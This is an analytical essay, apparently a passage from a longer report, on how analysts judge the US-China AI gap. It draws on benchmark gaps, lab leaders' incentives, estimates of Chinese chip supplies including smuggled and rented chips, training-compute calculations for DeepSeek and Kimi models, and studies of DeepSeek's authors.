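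*Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, a June 2025 World Economic Forum opinion article by a former Baidu employee, argues that people who judged China's prospects by its access to Nvidia chips "missed the bigger picture". Scarcity, it says, pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient, and some firms had stockpiled chips before export controls took effect. One of its examples is M1, a model that MiniMax trained on just 512 H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The article also calls China's rapid progress "all but inevitable", a claim that is easier to make after the progress has happened.

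The speakers at AGI-Next gave a better account of why a chip shortage hurts a follower less than it would hurt a leader. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that once somebody has proved that a method works, Chinese teams can usually work it out within months with very few chips. Finding a new method is harder, because most experiments fail and each one uses computing time. Lin said that American labs put a huge amount of computing power into research for the next generation, while his own team used most of its supply just to meet its delivery commitments.

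If Yao and Lin are right, a lab with few chips can stay close behind the frontier for years and still find it very hard to overtake. That fits the record since 2023 better than the idea that a chip shortage puts a fixed ceiling on progress, or that chips don't matter. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese labs now manage the chip shortage as a normal condition, but they spend scarce engineering time adapting their models to Chinese-made chips.

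### Waiting for a headline model

Analysts who revise their estimate of a lab only when it releases a famous model will tend to underestimate it beforehand and may overreact afterwards. After the alarm over DeepSeek's R1, the release of V4 caused little stir, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Council saw no sign in V4 that the gap with US models was shrinking and thought the model fitted the usual estimate of about seven months. Amodei's estimate for V3, the model R1 was built on, had been much the same, so the public reaction changed far more than the lag did.

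In the summer of 2026, the performance gap between American and Chinese models narrowed before opinion changed. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, calculated that the gap had averaged 10–15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. The June figure was due in large part to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The gap was therefore already at a record low when Kimi K3 came out in mid-July and the headlines began. But *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, reported the figures on July 23, a week after K3's launch.

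The same day, UK AISI and CAISI published their test of K3's hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A reader could conclude from that day's news either that China had almost caught up or that it was far behind.

By autumn the figures had diverged further. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. On December 8, the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) that no Chinese model was left in Artificial Analysis' top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. In January the two countries' best models had been only four points apart.

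The January and December gaps aren't fully comparable, because Artificial Analysis had changed its index to give more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks, where Chinese models are weaker. But the last six points of the difference came in little more than a month, when American labs released several new models and the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Anyone who last checked the gap in July would be badly out of date.

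The dates make this one of the better-supported explanations, at least for journalists, investors and politicians. It applies less to Epoch AI and CAISI, which measure many models, including ones that don't make the news.

### Incentives

Graylin points out that the people who talk most about a decisive race with China are American labs and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government money. A strong China helps their case. But the heads of American labs also have a reason to play down a Chinese competitor, as Hassabis and Amodei had with DeepSeek. Since self-interest can explain either kind of statement, it doesn't help predict whether an estimate will be too high or too low.

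Chinese lab leaders are in the same position. In January 2026 Z.ai's Tang Jie said at AGI-Next that the gap with America might still be widening, and the moderator ended the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for Chinese AI. By June Tang was much bolder. When Elon Musk guessed that China would have a model in the class of Anthropic's Fable 5 in "probably Q1" of 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Morales in *Elon Musk says that China will have a Fable 5-class AI model*. Tang may have been trying to attract funders in January and customers in June. He may also have sincerely changed his mind, since Z.ai released the much-praised GLM-5.2 that month.

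Critics of the observers have interests too. Hannas called American monitoring of foreign science "pathetic" in testimony where he also asked for a new national centre to do the kind of work he specialises in.

An unflattering admission is more believable than a boast. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek admitted to a lag of three to six months, even though its own benchmark scores suggested a shorter one.

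### Intelligence agencies

The Cipher Brief mainly argues that American intelligence agencies still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional national security threats and much less to economic competition, so a start-up with no military customers gets little attention. Analysts also have trouble talking to the Americans who understand the technology best. They must clear a series of bureaucratic hurdles before contacting counterparts in US industry, because the agencies treat such conversations as "foreign intelligence collection".

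The article cites as support the surprise that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed at DeepSeek. It acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because much of what the agencies knew is classified and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. The officials may have ignored a warning or never received one.

Hannas described a related problem in 2023, saying that agencies treat open-source intelligence (the analysis of published and commercially available information) as a mere "enabler" of secret collection. For foreign science, secret collection should support open-source work instead, because researchers publish so much of what they do.

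The best evidence for this comes from a review of how well US intelligence agencies warned about Covid. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee read classified reports from December 2019 and January 2020 and concluded that officials had got the most useful early warnings from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, according to Merchant (2023), in *Congress to the intel community*. Unlike the critics of the DeepSeek episode, these reviewers could read the secret material. Merchant also describes some mundane obstacles. Officers on classified networks often can't easily get onto the ordinary internet, and the CIA's open-source centre had its budget cut several years in a row.

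The review covered a virus rather than an AI lab, and one party wrote it. But DeepSeek's papers were freely available online in 2024, so the same obstacles would have mattered. CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency, has since taken on part of this work.

### Whether specialists saw DeepSeek coming

Some reply that DeepSeek surprised only people outside the AI field. Economy and Zegart (2025) discussed this on a podcast of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence and technology, attended a meeting at Stanford's AI institute a couple of weeks after the news about DeepSeek broke. She came away convinced that the company had surprised the markets and the CIA but none of the university's AI faculty, who had followed it for a couple of years. Elizabeth Economy, a China scholar, attended a meeting with people from American AI companies and found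 that she and some of the other China specialists were surprised, while the company people "were not at all surprised".

Economy's story counts against the theory that language is the main problem, because the people at her table who knew China best did worse than those who knew the technology. However, The Cipher Brief reports that many leading American AI developers were surprised too. Both podcast accounts also rely on what experts said after the event, when admitting surprise would have been embarrassing.

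None of these accounts cites a dated estimate published beforehand, which would settle the matter. Hannas came closest in 2023, when he called it misguided to treat China's lag in machine learning as permanent. He was right, but he gave no date by which China would catch up and no way to measure it. The Cipher Brief credits SemiAnalysis with early articles on DeepSeek's capabilities, but not with a forecast. The World Economic Forum article was published five months after R1. State of AI, an annual report on the industry, made a checkable forecast that a Chinese lab would reach first place on a major broad leaderboard. However, it did so after R1 and partly because of it.

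Specialists quite plausibly knew that DeepSeek was good, but there is no comparable evidence that they knew how good its next model would be or when it would appear.

### The view from China

China watches foreign research far more systematically than the United States does. Hannas and Chang (2019), in *China’s Access to Foreign AI Technology*, concluded that China's programmes give it early insight into foreign inventions, mostly by means that are not illegal. The effort began soon after the People's Republic was founded in 1949 and aimed to let China "leap past" basic research. It includes sending students abroad, inviting foreign experts and running what Hannas and Chang call a "world-class" system for monitoring scientific literature around the clock.

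A later study by CSET traces China's monitoring system to statutes from 1958 and estimates that it employs some 100,000 people, including collectors, analysts and field operatives. The system helped China develop nuclear weapons. Chinese officials turn to open sources first, whereas American agencies use them to support secret reporting. CSET suggests that language may be part of the reason, because Chinese has a single word, *qingbao*, for both intelligence and information.

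All this shows that China is good at finding useful technology, but not that Chinese analysts know how far ahead American labs are. An engineer can make good use of a Google paper without knowing what Google will release next year. Graylin also claims that the Chinese government knew as little about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025 as the American government did, though he cites no evidence.

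The Chinese observers with the best view of American AI probably work in Chinese labs. They read English papers, and a few have worked for American companies. Yet they disagree with each other as much as outsiders do. At AGI-Next, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao, who had worked at OpenAI, called the chance "quite high", and a few minutes later Lin put it at 20%.

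Chinese researchers' estimates of their labs' lag haven't been clearly better than American ones either. The Chinese researchers who spoke to Toner, Xiao and Ding in 2023 overstated the lag by at least ten months. DeepSeek's researchers understated it by two to five months in 2026, if CAISI was right. Reading English helps Chinese labs learn methods, but the leading American labs no longer publish much about how they build their best models, and outsiders can't read about models that haven't been released. Tang said in January that he was pessimistic because most American models are closed, so success among open models can give Chinese labs a false sense of how well they are doing.

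Chinese lab leaders may have an advantage in forecasting the progress of Chinese labs. In June Tang said that China would have a model on par with Anthropic's Mythos before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Britain's AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks built for testing hacking ability, though neither completed the hardest one. Tang was right about hacking, at least on these tests, and closer than Musk. But he was predicting the progress of Chinese labs, which he could see from the inside, so his forecast is weak evidence of how well he can judge American ones.

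### Labs in other countries

Observers study Chinese labs, even when they misjudge them, but give very little attention to labs elsewhere. When Axios listed foreign models that might follow Kimi K3, it gave most of those outside China a sentence or two each. South Korea's entry covers one company, Naver, whose model works best in Korean. The United Arab Emirates' entry covers the Falcon models, designed mainly around Arabic, and France's covers Mistral. None of these entries gives a test score or an estimate of how far behind the models are, and the list includes no Indian labs.

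Government evaluations can also miss progress outside the United States and China. The chart of progress over time that the US government's CAISI published with its test of DeepSeek V4 compares only American and Chinese models, so a lab in an allied country could improve quickly without appearing on it. Epoch AI does score some models from third countries, such as Mistral's.

Standard tests may also fail to measure what these labs do best. Lin told AGI-Next that he once asked Korean developers why they hadn't used Qwen to build their own model, Solar, which isn't on Axios' list. They answered that Qwen didn't understand any Korean. An observer comparing the two models on English or mathematics would have missed that. But Lin found the problem "very simple" to fix, so a local lab's advantage in its own language may not last.

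The neglect matters because these labs could suddenly close much of the gap with the frontier. Few have the resources of the Chinese labs, so it is unlikely that one of them will soon train a frontier model from scratch, but they could build on another lab's model. The American coding company Cursor presented Composer 2 as its own model, and it turned out to be a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with extra training. A lab in Seoul, Bengaluru or Abu Dhabi could do the same with the latest Chinese weights and come within months of the frontier. Analysts who watch for large chip purchases and long training runs would have no warning.

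The Japanese company Sakana AI uses American labs' models as interchangeable parts in its Fugu Ultra system, which it claims can match Mythos. A lab that relies on other companies' models could surprise observers with its systems' performance but have little potential of its own, since its suppliers could cut off its access or stop publishing their weights.

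## Estimating computing power from abroad

Claims that Chinese labs are short of chips depend on estimates of how many AI chips a country or lab can use, or of how much computing went into a particular model. Observers roughly estimate the number of chips from sales figures, customs records, court cases and satellite photographs. They calculate a model's training compute mostly from what its developer publishes, and these calculations can be quite accurate for open-weight models.

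ChinaTalk has published the most complete count for China, a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Its analyst was confident only that the total was right to within a factor of ten and would be "shocked" if it were much more accurate. The unit is also crude, because analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents just by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100, but it has a lot of fast memory and is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models for users.

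### Sales, customs records and factories

Legal purchases are the easiest part to estimate. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that Epoch AI compiles chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' notes and press reports. ChinaTalk's estimate of 460,000 H100-equivalents in legal imports is based largely on Epoch AI's data. Most of the error comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide until the export controls of October 2022, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. The A800, H800 and H20 are easier to estimate because Nvidia made them for Chinese buyers.

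Customs records can show trade that no company reports. Every shipment should appear twice, as one country's export and another's import, so an analyst can look for mismatches. In one comparison summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But these records count the value of servers, not the chips inside them, and two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling.

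A sudden jump in trade is harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year. The buyers could have been smugglers or companies building data centres in Malaysia.

Individual documents are more convincing but cover very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth $13.4 million, about 0.4% of the mismatch in the Malaysian figures. In Chinese government procurement records for July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips, often as one item in a much larger contract. Building plans give far bigger numbers, but they don't show that anyone obtained the chips.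 Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts.

For Chinese-made chips, ChinaTalk adds up company reports and arrives at 904,000 H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of them from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production in 2026 from the supply of memory, because every AI chip needs some and China is short of the fast kind. It calculates that Huawei has enough memory of various types for 1.5 million chips:

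- 750,000 with slower Chinese memory
- 430,000 with Samsung memory from a stockpile or from smugglers
- 240,000 with fast Chinese memory
- 80,000 with other smuggled memory

Together these chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce this year, with an upper bound of 6%. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's shipping plans, which makes it more believable. But it is based on the chips' specifications, and labs get less out of them in practice because the software for Chinese chips is, in Epoch AI's words, "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

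A change in American policy could make such forecasts obsolete. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached this figure by estimating both the diversion of chips and their resale.

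On the export side, Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China.

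Epoch AI then discounts allegations that may be false and scales up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting estimate is about 530,000. It depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. Epoch AI chose these numbers partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The evidence at the Chinese end comes from reporters' interviews with dealers. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks random values from ranges like these and records the spread of totals. This gives about 700,000 chips, and the final estimate combines the two results.

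Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's total to the end of 2025 is 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on CNAS's work, so the agreement adds less confidence than independent estimates would. The estimates are also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

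Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him. Huang's claim is also hard to reconcile with the indictments, though prosecutors have not yet proved most of the charges in court.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk estimates this rented capacity at about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, more than any other source, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst started with known projects, such as a large cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, added estimates from tender documents and press reports, and scaled up the total to allow for deals nobody has found.

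That multiplier is mostly guesswork. The analyst asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide, so ChinaTalk's figure could be much too low.

ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could train large models on these chips, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected, probably correctly, that delay shouldn't matter for training. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models there and take them home.

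### Adding up the chips

The table gives the estimates for China to roughly the end of 2025.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
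| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | ChinaTalk |

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ in which chips they count, so all of them may be roughly right. Epoch AI says that Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Its customs data suggest that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide.

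ChinaTalk also tried to check its total by estimating how much computing Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. This estimate also came to about 2.8 million. The analyst who made it hadn't seen the other figure, but described the method as "vibes-based guessing" and acknowledged that both figures could be wrong.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article noted that a Chinese official said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the official meant 8-bit arithmetic, and 1.6 million if he meant 16-bit, on which the H100 is half as fast. The 16-bit figure would be close to ChinaTalk's own figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

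### Satellite images and power supply

Big data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need cooling equipment, which is visible on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was cleared.

Analysts looked at the fans in a building's cooling towers to decide when it had started operating. A satellite photographs each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. The analysts saw these smears at the first building in June 2025. At another building in March 2026, they saw new cooling towers but no water vapour, and a crane still stood over the roof, so they judged that the building wasn't yet running at full capacity. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

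Epoch AI then estimates from the cooling equipment that the computers could draw 170 megawatts by August 2026. It assumes that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, allows for racks that are reportedly only 76% full, and arrives at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The page gives no error range. The estimate could be far off if the site uses a different type of chip, since more efficient Nvidia chips would do much more computing with the same power.

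The images also can't show whose models run inside. Horinger is large but accounts for only about 3% of ChinaTalk's national total, so a full count by satellite would have to cover dozens more sites. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on large clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds for this reason and leave China out of their chart of planned construction.

### The computing behind one model

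For a single model, analysts have a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the numbers. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation is therefore:

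6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴, a difference of about 3%, perhaps because the formula ignores some smaller parts of the computation. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would make the estimate 18 times too high.

Reported hardware use provides a check on the estimate of training compute. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which is 57 days if they all ran constantly. Dividing the estimated training compute by the total chip time gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, roughly a sixth of the H800's 8-bit peak. This is plausible because chips never reach their peak in a large training run.

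Both methods rely on DeepSeek's own figures. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights, but they cannot check the number of tokens or the chip-hours. Still, if DeepSeek had used several times as much computing power as its figures imply, it would have had to falsify both the token count and the chip-hours consistently.

Computing power is much harder to estimate for closed models. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that V3 was about as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His calculation, given in a footnote in Fist (2025), used an estimate of 3.65 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude, which would take 20,000 H800s three months, compared with 2,000 for V3. Epoch AI's table now gives 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same model and labels it "Speculative".

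### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's famous $5.576 million figure is what the training run would have cost a customer who rented the chips. DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out its earlier research and experiments, as well as the further training needed to build R1 on top of V3. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* pointed out in 2025 that the figure also excluded the price of buying the chips and the salaries of the people who used them. In Goodrich (2025), *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*, a technology analyst at the University of California cites outside estimates of close to $100 million once engineering and other accumulated costs are included. That is nearly 20 times as much, but it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure because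 it covers more expenses.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

People also argued about how many chips DeepSeek owned. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said on television in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't admit it because of export controls. He offered no evidence. SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 chips from the same generation, but that these included H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China.

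A smaller stock is better documented, but the evidence is older. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Those purchases were legal at the time. RUSI says DeepSeek also obtained its H800s before the United States restricted them in October 2023.

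DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips doesn't show how many the company has, since it describes one training run and a lab can own many more chips than it uses for its final run. A leaked transcript of remarks by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, may help. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, it describes the company's computing infrastructure in detail. For now, the estimate that DeepSeek has at least 10,000 chips is well supported, and 50,000 is a reasonable guess by a specialist firm.

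### The chips behind Kimi K3

The argument over Kimi K3 is about which chips Moonshot used. A week after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that Moonshot had obtained servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars companies from selling to Chinese firms. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

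Kratsios named a chip and a country, but in the quoted statement he didn't identify a data centre or give the number of chips or any dates. He may have had intelligence that he couldn't publish. Others dropped the word "likely" when they repeated the claim. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said soon afterwards that the White House had "stated" that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand (Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*).

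Whether Moonshot bought the servers or rented time on them matters because selling them to a Chinese company was forbidden. Epoch AI noted in April that American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China. Moonshot published K3's weights, so outsiders can count the model's parameters, but they can't tell from the weights which chips were used to train it.

More specific evidence about a different deal appeared in November. Bloomberg saw financing documents indicating that Moonshot had agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China, for $64.8 million. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the servers' owner, which calls itself a drone distributor on its website, bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot said that the documents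 were inaccurate and that it had no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records.

These documents give a place, a price and a number of servers, so they are much better evidence than the post on X. They don't show how Moonshot trained K3, though, because Moonshot released the model in July, before the deal. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, an eighth of the number DeepSeek used for V3.

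### From computing power to capability

Even a perfect estimate of training compute would be a poor guide to how good a model is. According to Epoch AI, xAI used about 100 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for V3. Grok 3 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the March 2025 version of V3 scored 137, a difference of about two months' progress at the frontier. R1, trained with slightly more compute than V3, scored just above Grok 3.

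Epoch AI lists the same training compute for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, but the April 2025 version scored 139 and the July version scored 145. The six-point difference equals about five months of frontier progress.

Falling training costs explain part of the difference. Fist told Congress that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, DeepSeek should have needed about 2.5 times less compute for V3 to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had finished training about eight months earlier. The estimates imply that it used 8 to 11 times less. Better engineering at DeepSeek may explain the rest, or the speculative figure for Claude may be too high.

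McGuire adds that Chinese labs can skip some of the expensive work by distilling American models. He notes that K3 often calls itself Claude. An estimate of a lab's training run would not show the computing power it saved through distillation.

China's national stock of chips is also far larger than one training run needs. Even the low end of ChinaTalk's range would be enough for almost 900 runs the size of V3's at the same time, so there was little reason to expect a national chip shortage to stop a single well-run lab from training a model like that.

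### What a shortage still limits

A lab with few chips can't run many experiments. The difference between the $5.6 million and $100 million figures for DeepSeek is largely the cost of work before the final run, including failed ideas. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

The next model is usually bigger, too. Less than two weeks after K3's launch, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot was planning a significantly larger successor and looking for more Blackwell chips. A large run needs many chips working together, so counting scattered smuggled chips may overstate how useful they are. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a big cluster of smuggled chips. Chinese chips may fill some of the gap. The delivery company Meituan says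 it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, though Tech Buzz China thought the claim uncertain enough to investigate.

Serving users also takes chips. DeepSeek stopped accepting new accounts when R1 became popular. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Goodrich thinks it's more likely that DeepSeek ran out of computing power. K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, and Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for it, more than some versions of the American flagship models cost.

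Prices may be the best public sign that the chip shortage is real. Bloomberg estimated that the rent in the Qingyang documents was about 350% above the US market rate. Assuming the documents are genuine, Moonshot would hardly have agreed to pay that much if it could easily get chips elsewhere.

The American licence rule of November 2026 made it harder to rent computing power abroad. *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* cites two people who said that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week the rule was announced. Moonshot's reported forecast of a year or more between major releases assumed that it would lose all its overseas computing power.

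If Moonshot slows down, that will be some evidence that rented chips were as important as ChinaTalk estimated. It won't be conclusive, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder at the same time, which could also delay the next Kimi.

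## Reading people, papers and company filings

Labs with similar chips can build very different models, so observers also look at who works at a lab, what its researchers publish and what the company spends. These things change slowly, and some are visible a year or more before a strong model appears. Collecting this information mostly takes patience, but it is much harder to know in advance which of it will identify the lab that goes on to build a strong model.

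### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied one lab's staff in unusual detail in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They took the 223 names on the five papers DeepSeek published from January 2024 to January 2025 and looked them up in OpenAlex, a research catalogue that lists each author's publications, citations, universities and employers, so they could trace moves between countries. The Hoover Institution published their update in June 2026, which added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4.

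| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors on every paper (the "Key Team") | 31 | 31 |
| Recorded only at Chinese institutions | 111 of 201 (55.2%) | 145 of 271 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, Key Team | 501 | 1,200 |

The update gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700 instead of 501, so the rise may have been smaller than the table suggests.

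Zegart and Johnston disputed the press's portrayal of DeepSeek's staff as young and untested. They pointed out that the Key Team's median of 501 citations was higher than the median of 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1. But this compares DeepSeek's core with everyone on the OpenAI list. DeepSeek's authors as a whole had a lower median than OpenAI's and averaged 1,059 citations against OpenAI's 4,403. DeepSeek's researchers were clearly not beginners, but the figures don't show that they were better established than their American rivals.

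Citations are also a late signal because they can rise after the success they might have helped to predict. The median citation count for all authors more than doubled in about a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's 2025 work.

Both studies found that most DeepSeek authors who had spent time in the United States had gone back to China, and treated this as an American failure to keep talent. But the studies started with the staff of a Chinese company, so nearly everyone in them was bound to have ended up in China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) instead tracked 100 researchers who had done their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Of these, 87 were still at American institutions by 2025, and only 10 had moved to Chinese ones.

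One of those ten was Yang Zhilin, who did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Even an accurate national retention rate can fail to show the move that matters most. An analyst who followed individual researchers would have had three years' notice of the company behind Kimi K3, but could not have known that it would do better than start-ups founded by other returning researchers.

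### Researchers who share a name

OpenAlex has trouble telling Chinese researchers apart because many different Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) explains that a database can then split one person's work across several profiles or merge several people into one. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) says OpenAlex may also undercount citations to some highly cited papers because it counts different versions of a paper separately.

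*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) cites earlier tests in which OpenAlex's author matching had an F1 score of about 0.82. F1 combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, and a perfect score is 1. In the paper's own spot check, 96 of 100 profiles were correct. However, that check covered people who had published at two top conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese researchers did, and DeepSeek's staff are harder to match correctly.

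The DeepSeek studies show signs of this problem. The first lists four authors who had apparently never studied or worked in China, including Erhang Li, whom it places at Intel in Britain. But the author list in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that DeepSeek still had an Erhang Li on its research team in September 2026. The first study also lists Boston Children's Hospital as a current employer.

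The two studies also give different career histories for the Key Team. In the 2025 study, 14 of the 28 members with known affiliations had been only at Chinese institutions, compared with ten of 31 in the 2026 study. Hardly any of them can have taken a job abroad while working on every DeepSeek paper, so most of the difference probably came from changes in the database. The 31 members in the 2026 study must also include someone the first study left out. Fuli Luo, who was on the 2025 list, is not among V4's authors, so at most 30 of the original members can have worked on all seven papers.

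The 53.5% could be several points off in either direction, because merged profiles add foreign employers that a researcher never had and split profiles leave out real ones. Merging also adds other people's citations, which may partly explain why the 80 authors with American affiliations look like the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. Still, errors of this size would not change the main finding that about half of DeepSeek's researchers have never worked or studied outside China.

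### What the same study would have shown in mid-2024

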